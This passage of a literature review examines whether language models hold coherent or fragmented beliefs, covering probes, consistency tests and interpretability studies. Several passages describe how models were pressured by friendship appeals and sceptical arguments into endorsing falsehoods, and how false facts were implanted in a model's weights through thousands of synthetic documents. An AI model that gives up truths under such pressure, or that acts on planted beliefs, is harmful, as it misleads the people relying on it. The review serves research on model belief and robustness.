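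The predictions for the best models also transferred to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two of the framings and predicted choices in the third. They then did the same across domains, and across framings and domains together. For these models, concordance was close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A model that had learned one habit for bets and a separate one for medical thresholds would be unlikely to produce this result. Predictions for weaker models became significantly less accurate in these tests.

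For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that came from using all the other answers, though the share was lower for weak models. This is encouraging for evaluations such as MASK, which try to detect lies by comparing what a model says with what it believes.

Answers can also look inconsistent when they come from a single belief. A model that says an event is 60% likely but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 might simply demand more confidence before it accepts anything called a bet, rather than hold a separate belief for betting. Smolin and Wilder often found higher thresholds for bets in weaker models, but these effects had largely disappeared in the strongest.

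The researchers measure only how well attributing a belief predicts behaviour, which is the interpretationist's standard. They grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs. The prompts for a case all contain the same information, so any stable way of weighing a patient's age and blood pressure would make the answers agree, whether or not it amounts to belief.

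### Whether a second number helps

A model with two fragments could need two numbers for each case. Smolin and Wilder tested this by giving each case a second hidden number, which could shift the decisions in either direction while the stated probability still followed the first. They fitted this version for all nine models in all three domains, and its predictions were almost identical to the simpler version's.

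This counts against some kinds of divided belief. If one belief state guided a model's stated probabilities of disease and another guided its choices, and the two disagreed about which patients were at risk, the stated probabilities would predict the choices poorly. A second number should then have improved the predictions, but it didn't for these models and tasks.

But the prompts were not designed to call up conflicting fragments. They varied the question and the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and none contained a false claim or switched to another language. They also asked for judgments about unfamiliar patients and games, whereas a language model's fragments are most likely to involve facts it has learned more than once in different forms. A model could therefore pass this test even if it named different capitals for the same country in English and Swahili.

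The test could also miss a disagreement between two fragments that was the same in every case, because a second number per patient helps only when the fragments disagree more about some cases than about others. For example, if a model's odds of disease were always half as high when it was betting as when it was stating a probability, a lower α for the bets would account for the gap, and one number per patient would still predict both the bets and the stated probabilities.

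To look for fragmented beliefs, researchers could give a model several hundred claims about capital cities and ask for probabilities, bets and travel plans in both English and Swahili. If its English answers about some countries did little to predict its Swahili answers, assigning each claim two probabilities instead of one should predict its responses better. Two probabilities should also predict better if half the prompts included a false sentence from an encyclopedia, but the model might only be playing along with that sentence, so the improvement would not by itself show a second belief.

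### Runs that share their reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can reason differently each time, because chance affects which words it picks. To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without asking for a number, then asked for a probability five times after each stretch of reasoning. With 30 cases per domain, this produced 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

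Runs that shared a stretch of reasoning agreed more with one another than with other runs on the same case. Typically, about half of the variation within a case came from which reasoning a run had followed. For example, if a model gave answers of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 after one stretch of reasoning, and 0.38, 0.40 and 0.42 after another, nearly all of the variation would come from the difference in reasoning. If the answers after both stretches were scattered around 0.3, none of the variation would come from that difference.

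They also had the model reason through each case in 20 separate runs and collected all 16 outputs after each run. A run's answers usually gave a fair idea of another run's answers on the same case, but they predicted the rest of its own answers better, sometimes much better. Runs of the same model therefore start with similar views, which can diverge as they reason.

This looks more like revising a belief than holding fragmented beliefs. To explain answers by fragmentation, we have to specify in advance which circumstances activate which belief state, and here that depends on chance. Similarly, a doctor who thinks through the same difficult case on two different days may reach two different conclusions, but we wouldn't say she had held both all along.

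### Inconsistencies that look like noise

A single belief state can also produce judgments that break the rules of probability. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models broke these rules systematically, in ways that resemble human errors. When they asked repeatedly about the same event, the answers varied most for events of intermediate probability and least for events near 0 or 1. One noisy belief state is enough to produce this pattern, because estimates from small samples vary in the same way. If someone judges a probability p by recalling ten similar cases, the variance of her estimates is p(1 − p)/10, so their standard deviation is about 0.16 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9.

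The size of an inconsistency also matters. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities models gave to pairs of statements with their conditional probabilities, such as the probability of one statement given the other. At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent, but most needed only modest adjustments to become so. A strict test fails both a model that gives p a probability of 0.70 and not-p 0.31 and a model that gives 0.95 to each, but only the second result is a reason to suspect fragmented beliefs.

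In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update their beliefs on new evidence as Bayes' rule requires, given the models' own probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of two diagnoses a 50% probability and says that a symptom is four times as likely under the first. If the patient has the symptom, the model should raise the first diagnosis to 80%. An answer of 65% would be inconsistent with its other numbers. The researchers tried several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while in others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

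The rules of thumb often did better on later tasks than exact calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities the models use in their calculations are inaccurate. The 65% might therefore be the well-informed answer, and "four times as likely" the mistake. A model may have information that it uses to judge a case as a whole but can't express when asked for the separate probabilities. That would suggest fragments like Lucille's rather than contradictory ones like Lewis's.

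Some of these failures shrink as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more coherently. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke Bayes' rule but did far better when they could reason first and run code. If a mistake disappears when the model can do the calculation, it is better explained as an arithmetic error than as a conflict between standing beliefs.

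### When stated confidence and choices come apart

The chess player Ron followed one belief state when he moved and another when he gave advice, so fragments might also show up as differences between a model's choices and its answers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that apply whatever the model's preferences are.

The sufficiency test checks whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information about the patient that affects its decision. Suppose the model gives two groups of patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to have the disease more often, its decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out. The monotonicity test checks whether the model's choices move in a consistent direction as the stated probability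 rises.

Yamin and colleagues gave four medical tasks to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason a lot and the other very little. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts so that neither answer could influence the other. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, though often by a small amount. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 or 6% for the others. Choices rose clearly with the stated probability in nine combinations. Only Llama, on the task about feverish children, clearly violated monotonicity.

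A model with only one belief state can still fail the sufficiency test. If its stated probability and its decision are both noisy readings of one belief, the two together reveal more about that belief than either does alone. A model that rounds its probabilities to a figure such as 20% would also leave information out. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by inferring z from all 16 outputs. For their most capable models, the decisions then carried little further information about the truth, with violations below 5% by their measure. They used different tasks and mostly newer models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but their results fit noise better than a split between what models say and what they choose.

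Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and concluded that models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions. Yamin and colleagues object that the paper had no formal account of when the two should match. A model that turns down a favourable bet may just have a preference against betting. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up by Yamin and others found that models tend to use their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A gap between confidence and action can therefore come from a model's preferences rather than a second belief.

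A model's choices can agree with what it says even when its probabilities are incoherent. Suppose half of a group of patients have high blood sugar, and a model puts the risk of diabetes at 30% for them and 10% for the rest. It should put the risk for the whole group at 20%. Yamin and colleagues found that models, including ones that did well on the tests of choice, often missed such averages by much more than a simple statistical predictor did.

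### Beliefs that shift during a conversation

A model's answers change more when other text comes between them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, then asked again after the models had debated, read or done research. They also checked which tools the models chose for tasks where the choice implied an opinion.

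After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5's stated position had shifted 54.7% of the time and its behaviour 40.6%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%. GPT-5's stated position shifted 72.7% of the time when another model used factual information to persuade it. Reading had a smaller effect, with the largest change in Grok 4, which shifted 27.2% of its stated political positions after reading long texts. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions after doing its own research, so little of the movement on those questions can be due to chance.

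Most of this looks like revision, because the models received arguments and information between the two answers, and the questions were contested ones on which people change their minds too. The difference between words and behaviour is harder to interpret. When Geng and colleagues lengthened the conversation, stated positions moved early while behaviour kept changing. We would expect this if new information reached the state that guides speech before the state that guides action, as in Egan's example of the power cut. We would also expect it if a single belief had to change more to affect behaviour than to affect speech. The overall percentages can't separate these explanations, because they don't show whether the same questions produced both kinds of change.

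Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to change models' answers through pressure instead of evidence. They told models that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, 2 + 2 = 5, and Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The models rejected these claims at first. The researchers then appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything, and used the models' earlier concessions against them.

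All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted that Barcelona was the capital after the researchers told them that friends should trust each other. Eight newer models, tested in February 2026, often saw through such appeals, but each still gave way in at least one conversation, mostly after sceptical arguments about their own knowledge. Sokol and colleagues conclude that models treat even basic facts as claims to defend by argument, and give them up when they run out of replies. A person might admit that she can't answer the argument and still say that Madrid is the capital, but the researchers didn't test this contrast by putting people through the same conversations.

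Sokol and colleagues also use a generous criterion. They count a model as giving way if it endorses the falsehood or suspends judgment about the truth in at least one of five runs. The results therefore show that models can give way, but not how often they do or that their beliefs changed. The paper lists accommodation, obedience to instructions and reasoning from a supposition among the other possible explanations. GPT-4o, for example, described a flat Earth where the horizon is the edge of a plain and the Sun circles overhead like a lamp. We would expect such a connected picture from a belief fragment, but a novelist could also write it without believing it.

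Asking about another country in the same conversation could help show whether a model doubts its answer or is just going along with the user. An argument that the model can't trust its training data applies to Paris as much as to Madrid. If the model withdraws its claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain but still says without hedging that Paris is the capital of France, the argument probably hasn't lowered its confidence.

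### Disagreement between conversations

Researchers have to compare answers from separate conversations to find standing beliefs that conflict. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate prompts give different estimates of one underlying set of probabilities. If no single set of probabilities fits a model's answers, either its beliefs are incoherent or its answers don't convey them faithfully.

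A model's beliefs may also be split into fragments that are each coherent but contradict one another. Suppose a model is 95% sure in one kind of conversation that Paris is the capital of France, and 95% sure in another that it isn't. In each conversation, we charge the model 95 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the belief it holds there is true. It pays $1.90 in total and gets back one dollar. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Yet the model's beliefs are coherent within each conversation. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that checks of this kind test judgments attributed to a single agent, so we can't tell from the result whether we have found one incoherent believer or two coherent ones.

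Filbry and colleagues test the question more directly. They ask a model for related probabilities in separate chats, then ask for all of them in a single chat. The probabilities have to fit together. For instance, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. If a model broke such rules only across chats, that would fit the view that its beliefs are split into fragments. But noise would produce some of the same failures, and in a single chat the model can see its earlier answers and adjust later ones to match. To support the fragment view, the researchers would also have to show that particular kinds of chat reliably produced particular answers.

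Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a coherent model may still give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions that avoid both problems, asked each one 20 times, and used another model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. A model scores 1 if all its answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. These models also did extremely well on 20 short factual questions asked in three framings, such as a neutral one, one with a promised reward and one with a threat. Such changes in framing don't seem to activate conflicting fragments in these models.

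Models with further training on a narrow task did much worse. One that had learned to write insecure code described itself in five incompatible ways when Graham and colleagues asked who it was. These answers contradict each other, but the prompt was the same each time, so no elicitation condition explains which answer appeared. A second model had learned facts that matched Hitler's biography, and other researchers had described it as taking on his persona. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who they were as when they asked who it was. A model with a consistent persona would not confuse itself with the user, so the training seems to have made the model prone to mention Hitler without giving it a second set of beliefs.

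A model may also have no settled belief state to report. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* tests models in a guessing game where they must choose a secret target and answer yes/no questions about it. The target implied by their answers shifts during the game. If a model never settled on a target, its conflicting answers don't express conflicting beliefs about what it chose.

Asking about a fact and related facts can help to distinguish a belief from an isolated answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses this idea to estimate the odds that a model's belief is structured. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a structured belief about the French capital answers each related question correctly 90% of the time, and a model that has only memorised the word "Paris" does so 50% of the time. If the answers are independent, each correct one multiplies the odds of a structured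 belief by 1.8, and five multiply them by about 19. The same check works if the model answers "New York", although a model that was playing along could also pass.

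## Conflicting answers inside the network

A model that believes a false sentence and a model that plays along with it may give the same answers to every further question, but their activations might still differ. If a network marks statements as true or false while it works out an answer, and researchers could read those marks, they could check whether the network still marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true when it names New York as the capital.

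### Training a probe to read truth

The usual tool is a probe, like the ones that detect whether a subject is plural. Levinstein and Herrmann describe how to train one for truth. Researchers collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and feed each one to the model. They save the activations for the last word at one of the later layers, because only the last word can draw on the whole sentence. The probe receives only these activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it until the output is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones.

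The researchers then test the probe on a subject it wasn't trained on, in case it has only learned something specific to sentences about animals or cities. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on five subjects at a time and tested them on a sixth, with impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and their probes classified between 69 and 97% of the sentences correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

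Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences. A probe that detects truth should classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as accurately as "The earth orbits the sun". But on negated scientific facts, probes trained on affirmative sentences were right only 37 to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the affirmative versions of the same facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies, but accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. Perhaps they responded to familiar pairings, such as the earth and the sun, and were little affected by the negation.

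Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to give the two statements outputs p⁺ and p⁻ that add up to 1, as probabilities should. The training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Burns and colleagues' probes often classified more than 80% of statements correctly, slightly better than the models' own answers. This suggested that a network could represent a statement as true while outputting that it is false.

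When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, its accuracy was only 50 to 57%. Most of the probes had learned to recognise negation instead of truth. At one layer, the average output was 0.99 for affirmative sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, which satisfies the formula almost perfectly. The outputs also aren't credences, because training pushes them towards certainty however unsure the model is. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of only 0.0001.

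Better training sentences would help only up to a point. Researchers can label a sentence only when its truth is settled, and settled truths are usually also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that had learned to detect what most people believe would keep favouring Paris after the encyclopedia sentence, whatever the model had come to believe. A probe might also detect what a character in the text believes.

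### When the probe and the answer disagree

Probes are sometimes right when a model's answers are wrong. One possible explanation is that the model's activations contain correct information that its answers don't reflect. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with answers in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations favours "no". On crowdsourced factual claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50% of the time and the probe's 71%. The gap was smaller on science questions, where the model's answers were right 84% of the time and the probe's 89%.

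If a model represents the truth internally but answers otherwise, there should be cases where the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found few such cases on two of their three question sets. The third set, of crowdsourced claims, had more, but it also had many cases where the probe was wrong. Usually the probe, the answer or both were uncertain. For example, the model might give a confident wrong answer while the probe's estimate was near 50%. The probe and the answers might also each do better on different questions.

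Combining the probe's answers with the model's own raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5% for GPT-J, so the probe had not captured everything the model knew about them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the activations feed several routes to a prediction, which don't all carry the same information. This resembles the case of Lucille, who could recognise the name Gretl but not produce it, more than that of a person with two incompatible maps. The comparison favoured the probes, because they had many training examples, while the models answered from a single prompt format that may have suited them badly.

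### How context shifts the reading

A probe for truth should sometimes respond to context. If we read that four children are playing in water, we should become more confident that they are wet. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this in versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one set of questions, the model was given some premises, such as "December is in winter in New York", and then a claim about which month has the shortest days. One type of probe on the smaller Llama model gave an average reading of 0.50 for a claim on its own. Premises that supported the claim raised the average to 0.78, and premises that contradicted it lowered the average to 0.24.

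In probes trained on claims without premises, unrelated sentences and strings of random characters often shifted the reading about as much as the real premises did. Training the probes on claims with premises reduced this problem but didn't remove it. So a drop in the reading for "Paris is the capital of France" after the encyclopedia sentence doesn't by itself show that the model has accepted that sentence. We would have to compare the drop with the effect of a garbled or irrelevant sentence in the same place.

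Schouten and colleagues also labelled some premises "correct" and others "incorrect". A model that relied on the text rather than its own view of when winter falls would follow these labels. In the later layers of OLMo, the labels had much more effect on the version with assistant training than on the version without it. The researchers suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent a text's assertions as true, even when they conflict with the model's own evaluation.

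We might expect a network with two conflicting judgments to keep one that ignores the context and another that takes it into account, perhaps in different layers. Schouten and colleagues looked for a layer where a probe was better than chance but unaffected by the premises, and there didn't seem to be one. This is evidence against those models keeping an original judgment that the context doesn't change. It is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger. Such simple probes could also miss a judgment stored in a more complicated form.

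In a final experiment, Schouten and colleagues changed the activations for the premises so that the probe would read them as less true. The probe's readings then fell by up to about ten percentage points for claims that the premises supported, and rose for claims they contradicted. The direction the probe found in the activations therefore seems to play some part in how the model gets from a premise to a conclusion. However, they measured the effect with the same probe, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the model's answers would have changed.

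### Four standards applied to a pair of beliefs

After finding that probes failed easily, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether a representation in a network is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each standard is a matter of degree. They devised the standards for beliefs in general, and each is harder to apply when the beliefs conflict.

Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because such beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so we can't require accuracy of each. We could instead check the probe on undisputed facts before using it to read what the model represents about France.

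Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to illustrate a danger in training probes for accuracy. A man forecasts share prices well by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing the answer, so his forecasts don't show what his uncle thinks. Suppose a model consistently mistook New York for the capital of France, and a probe's training data included a correctly labeled sentence about France's capital. The probe might learn to convert the model's mistake into the right answer, and researchers would then never discover the false belief.

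Coherence requires a probe's readings for a statement and its negation to fit together, and to stay the same when the statement is reworded. The same method should work for combinations of statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A model with contradictory beliefs will fail this standard if we pool readings from different circumstances, so we should apply it separately to each supposed fragment. After the encyclopedia sentence, for example, a probe should read both "The capital of France is New York" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt the standard partly because it lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way, so we would need to find two such views to credit a model with two fragments.

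Uniformity requires one method of reading to work across different subjects. Without it, we could mistake a difference in how the network encodes truth for a difference in belief. If a high number in some direction stood for truth in English text and falsehood in Swahili text, a probe trained on English would make the model appear to disbelieve in Swahili everything it believes in English. We could test for this by checking the probe on claims about Italy and Japan in both languages. If only the readings about France disagree, a difference in encoding probably isn't the cause.

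A model might track truth piecemeal. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth that a probe could read everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark (2023) found cases where the direction for truth differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities, and they take this as weak evidence against a uniform representation.

Finally, the model has to use the representation as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine altering the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to make the sentence count as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper to someone who wants to stay dry, it was probably using the representation. To test for two contradictory beliefs, we would weaken the New York representation and check whether the model's plans and related answers changed after the encyclopedia sentence while its answers to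 plain questions stayed the same. The test is hard to interpret if we don't know what the model is trying to do, because true beliefs would help it deceive someone as well as inform them.

### Paris and New York in two models

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to track two competing answers inside a network. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B on factual questions that the models answered correctly when given no contradicting claims. They then added false claims like the one in the France example, let the model reason in writing, and tracked both answers in its activations until it gave its final answer.

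One method reads a model's activations without training a probe. It copies the activations from one position and layer into a separate run of the same model, where they replace the last word of the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The model then continues the text as though the copied activations stood for the subject. If it writes about New York, the activations represented New York in a form the model could put into words.

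For each position i and layer ℓ, the score ψ is 1 if the name of the answer turns up in any of several such continuations, and 0 if it doesn't. The Belief Dominance of an answer b during a piece of reasoning g is the average score:

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| × L)) × Σᵢ Σ_ℓ ψ(hᵢ,ℓ, b)

|g| is the number of positions, L is the number of layers, and hᵢ,ℓ is the activations at position i and layer ℓ. For example, 20 positions in 10 layers make 200 position-layer pairs. If Paris turns up in 40 of them and New York in 120, their Belief Dominance scores are 0.2 and 0.6. Subtracting the score of the false answer, New York, from that of the true answer, Paris, gives −0.4, so New York dominates. The researchers used a range of layers in the upper half of each network and left out positions where neither answer turned up.

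The table shows the median difference over 300 factual questions. Positive numbers favour the true answer.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
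| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

An encyclopedia moved both models further towards the false answer than an anonymous Reddit post did. The instructions also had the expected effects. Llama stayed closer to what it had learned in training, and its median favoured the true answer even under the instruction to treat the user as authoritative. In both models, the difference tended to be positive when the final answer was true and negative when it was false.

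To test whether the representations influence the answer, the researchers strengthened the representation of the losing answer. They took activations from a position where they could decode only that answer and added them at intervals while the model reasoned, stopping just before the final answer. On factual questions, this moved Gemma towards the losing answer in 85.4% of cases when that answer was false and 66.7% when it was true. For Llama, the figures were 75.5% and 83.3%. Without a systematic effect, each figure would be about 50%.

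For these percentages, the researchers counted a case as a success if the gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction. The model calculates the probabilities of its next word from these scores. If Paris led New York by 3 points before the intervention and by 2.5 afterwards, that counted as a success, although the model would still most likely have said "Paris". The result supports a causal influence on the choice, but it doesn't mean that the researchers could reverse the answer in 85% of cases.

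### Believed, or only mentioned

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in the network in response to a prompt. By this definition, a model has two conflicting beliefs whenever it represents both Paris and New York as possible answers to the same question. But someone who reads a ridiculous claim about New York also has New York in mind, and that doesn't mean she believes the claim.

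Control sentences that mentioned the false answer without claiming it was correct, such as "New York is a city", lowered the difference by 0.11 in Gemma and 0.12 in Llama. Asserting the false answer lowered it by a further 0.69 in Gemma and 0.28 in Llama. Most of the effect therefore comes from asserting the answer, though in Llama mentioning it accounts for nearly a third.

This separates an assertion from a bare mention, but not an answer the model accepts from one it considers and rejects. A model might write three sentences about why New York can't be the capital, and activations from all three might decode as "New York". The researchers hope that averaging over the whole reasoning will reduce the effect of brief mentions, such as a short denial, but averaging would help less with a long one. Belief Dominance also records only that a city's name comes up, not whether the activations represent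 that city as the capital of France. Some of the score may reflect how often the written reasoning names each city, and the researchers leave comparing the activations with that text to future work.

The steering experiment has a similar weakness. Adding activations that contain New York could make the words "New York" more likely without changing how the model represents France. We could test this by asking the model which river runs through the French capital. If the intervention changes the answer from the Seine to the Hudson, it has done more than make those words more likely.

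The researchers also tested whether models can detect which answer dominates. They showed each model 30 questions, each with a numbered label recording whether an answer's dominance had been low, medium or high, and asked it to label new questions. The model wasn't told what the labels meant. On the factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48% of the time and Llama 46 to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers injected the false answer into Gemma's activations without changing the text, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high on 47% of questions, up from 17%. So models have some access to the strength of a competing answer. This falls well short of acknowledging a contradiction, which Sommer and Lombrozo require before they credit a person with inconsistent beliefs.

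### False facts that training implants

In the France case, the false claim comes from the prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the weights of Llama 3.3 70B and then measured how deeply the model believed them. Some were plausible reports of recent events. Others were subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air) or blatant falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law).

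In their most successful method, the researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim is true. They then trained the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with putting a persuasive instruction in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

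One measure of a belief's depth is whether the model uses the claim when nobody asks about it. After training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, Slocum and colleagues asked it to program a smart oven and to estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. They also tested whether the model kept the belief when challenged, for example by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They then used probes to compare the implanted claims with things the model had learned normally.

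Directly editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Models that received the claim in a prompt used it in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on the documents usually kept it, and in debates they cited supporting details from the invented world. The exceptions were mainly blatant falsehoods, which these models gave up much more easily.

The probe results were less clear. Slocum and colleagues trained one kind of probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims, it classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false, whether the model had been trained on the claim or only prompted with it. If that classification were enough for belief, the prompted models would have believed claims that they soon abandoned. A defender of the probe could reply that they did believe them but were easily persuaded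 otherwise. Either way, the probe doesn't distinguish firm belief from the immediate effect of a prompt, so a similar result after the encyclopedia sentence wouldn't show that a model had stopped playing along.

For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to separate falsehoods from truths, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false claims, but failed on all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

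A probe that detects an implanted claim may be responding to something other than disbelief. Some of the features behind one probe's readings respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the network may represent implanted claims partly as suppositions. Others respond to how normal a text seems, and the invented documents contain unusually many words that express surprise, so the probe may have detected traces of how the documents were written.

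It is less clear whether the original knowledge remains alongside the implanted claim. In one test, Qwen3-32B reasoned at length about cakes after being trained on the false temperature. It recalled that 350°F is common advice, considered both figures, and settled on 450°F. The model had kept some of the old information, but someone can know the common advice and think it wrong without having contradictory beliefs. Longer reasoning, at least up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently weaken the implanted claims, and models rarely reversed an answer they had adopted early.

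The model with the false law of gravity is a better candidate for holding two beliefs. It uses the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked what is false in a text that states the law, it can identify the law as the mistake. The false answer comes from the weights, not from a claim in the problem. The two tasks are also elicitation conditions that we can state in advance, and the training changed the model's behaviour much more in one than in the other.

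However, the request for a critique implies that the text contains a mistake, and a model may simply pick the most suspicious claim. The researchers could ask it to find mistakes in accurate physics texts and see whether it rejects those too. They could also ask about consequences of the law, such as what happens to gravity at twice the distance. It falls to an eighth under the false law and to a quarter under the true one. If the model consistently answered an eighth while solving problems and a quarter while reviewing other people's work, that would be much better evidence of two fragments than its judgment of a single sentence.

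### Information that many tasks share

Research on Claude suggests that much of the information it reasons with is shared across different kinds of questions. This would make contradictions harder to produce than if the network stored a separate copy of each fact for every kind of question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) takes its central idea from a theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious and isolated, but a small amount of information enters a "workspace" that many other processes can use.

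The paper looks for information that the model is in a position to talk about, whether or not it does so. For each layer ℓ, it calculates the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The fraction measures how a small change in the activations at position t would affect the final layer at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. E is the average over positions and a thousand prompts. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves each activation pattern's general tendency to make the model use a certain word. Applying the matrix to the activations at any moment produces a ranked list of words, and the paper calls the patterns behind these words the J-space.

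Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment that bears on separate copies. The researchers gave Claude four prompts that asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. In each case they replaced the pattern for "France" in the J-space with the one for "China". Claude then answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Because the same change redirected all four answers, they must have drawn on the same representation of the country. Belief Dominance lacks this kind of test, which can rule out an added preference for the word "China" because that preference wouldn't make a model say "yuan".

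This sharing is limited, since the J-space makes up under 10% of the network's activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once, according to Anthropic. When the researchers removed its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps.

In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Different information about the same passage guided different tasks, much as one belief state guided Ron's chess moves and another guided his advice. The researchers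 created this conflict by intervening, so the experiment doesn't show that such conflicts arise on their own. Continuing a text in Spanish may also be a practised skill that involves no belief about which language it is. But the experiment shows that changing the information behind one kind of behaviour can leave another kind unchanged.

A word in the J-space isn't a belief either. In its summary, Anthropic says only that the word is on the model's mind, and when the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the concept became more active than if they had never mentioned it. A list containing "France", "Paris" and "China" doesn't show which country the model thinks Paris is the capital of. The basic method also detects only single-token concepts, so it may miss a name such as "New York" unless researchers extend it to phrases.

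The J-space could still help identify a model that is playing along. When Claude plays a character other than itself, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear there at the start of each turn. If "fictional" also appeared when a model answered "New York" after the encyclopedia sentence, but not when it answered the plain question, we would have reason to think it was going along with the text. If the word didn't appear, we would learn less, because the researchers consider the method an approximate and incomplete reading of what the model has available.

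## Which entity would hold the beliefs

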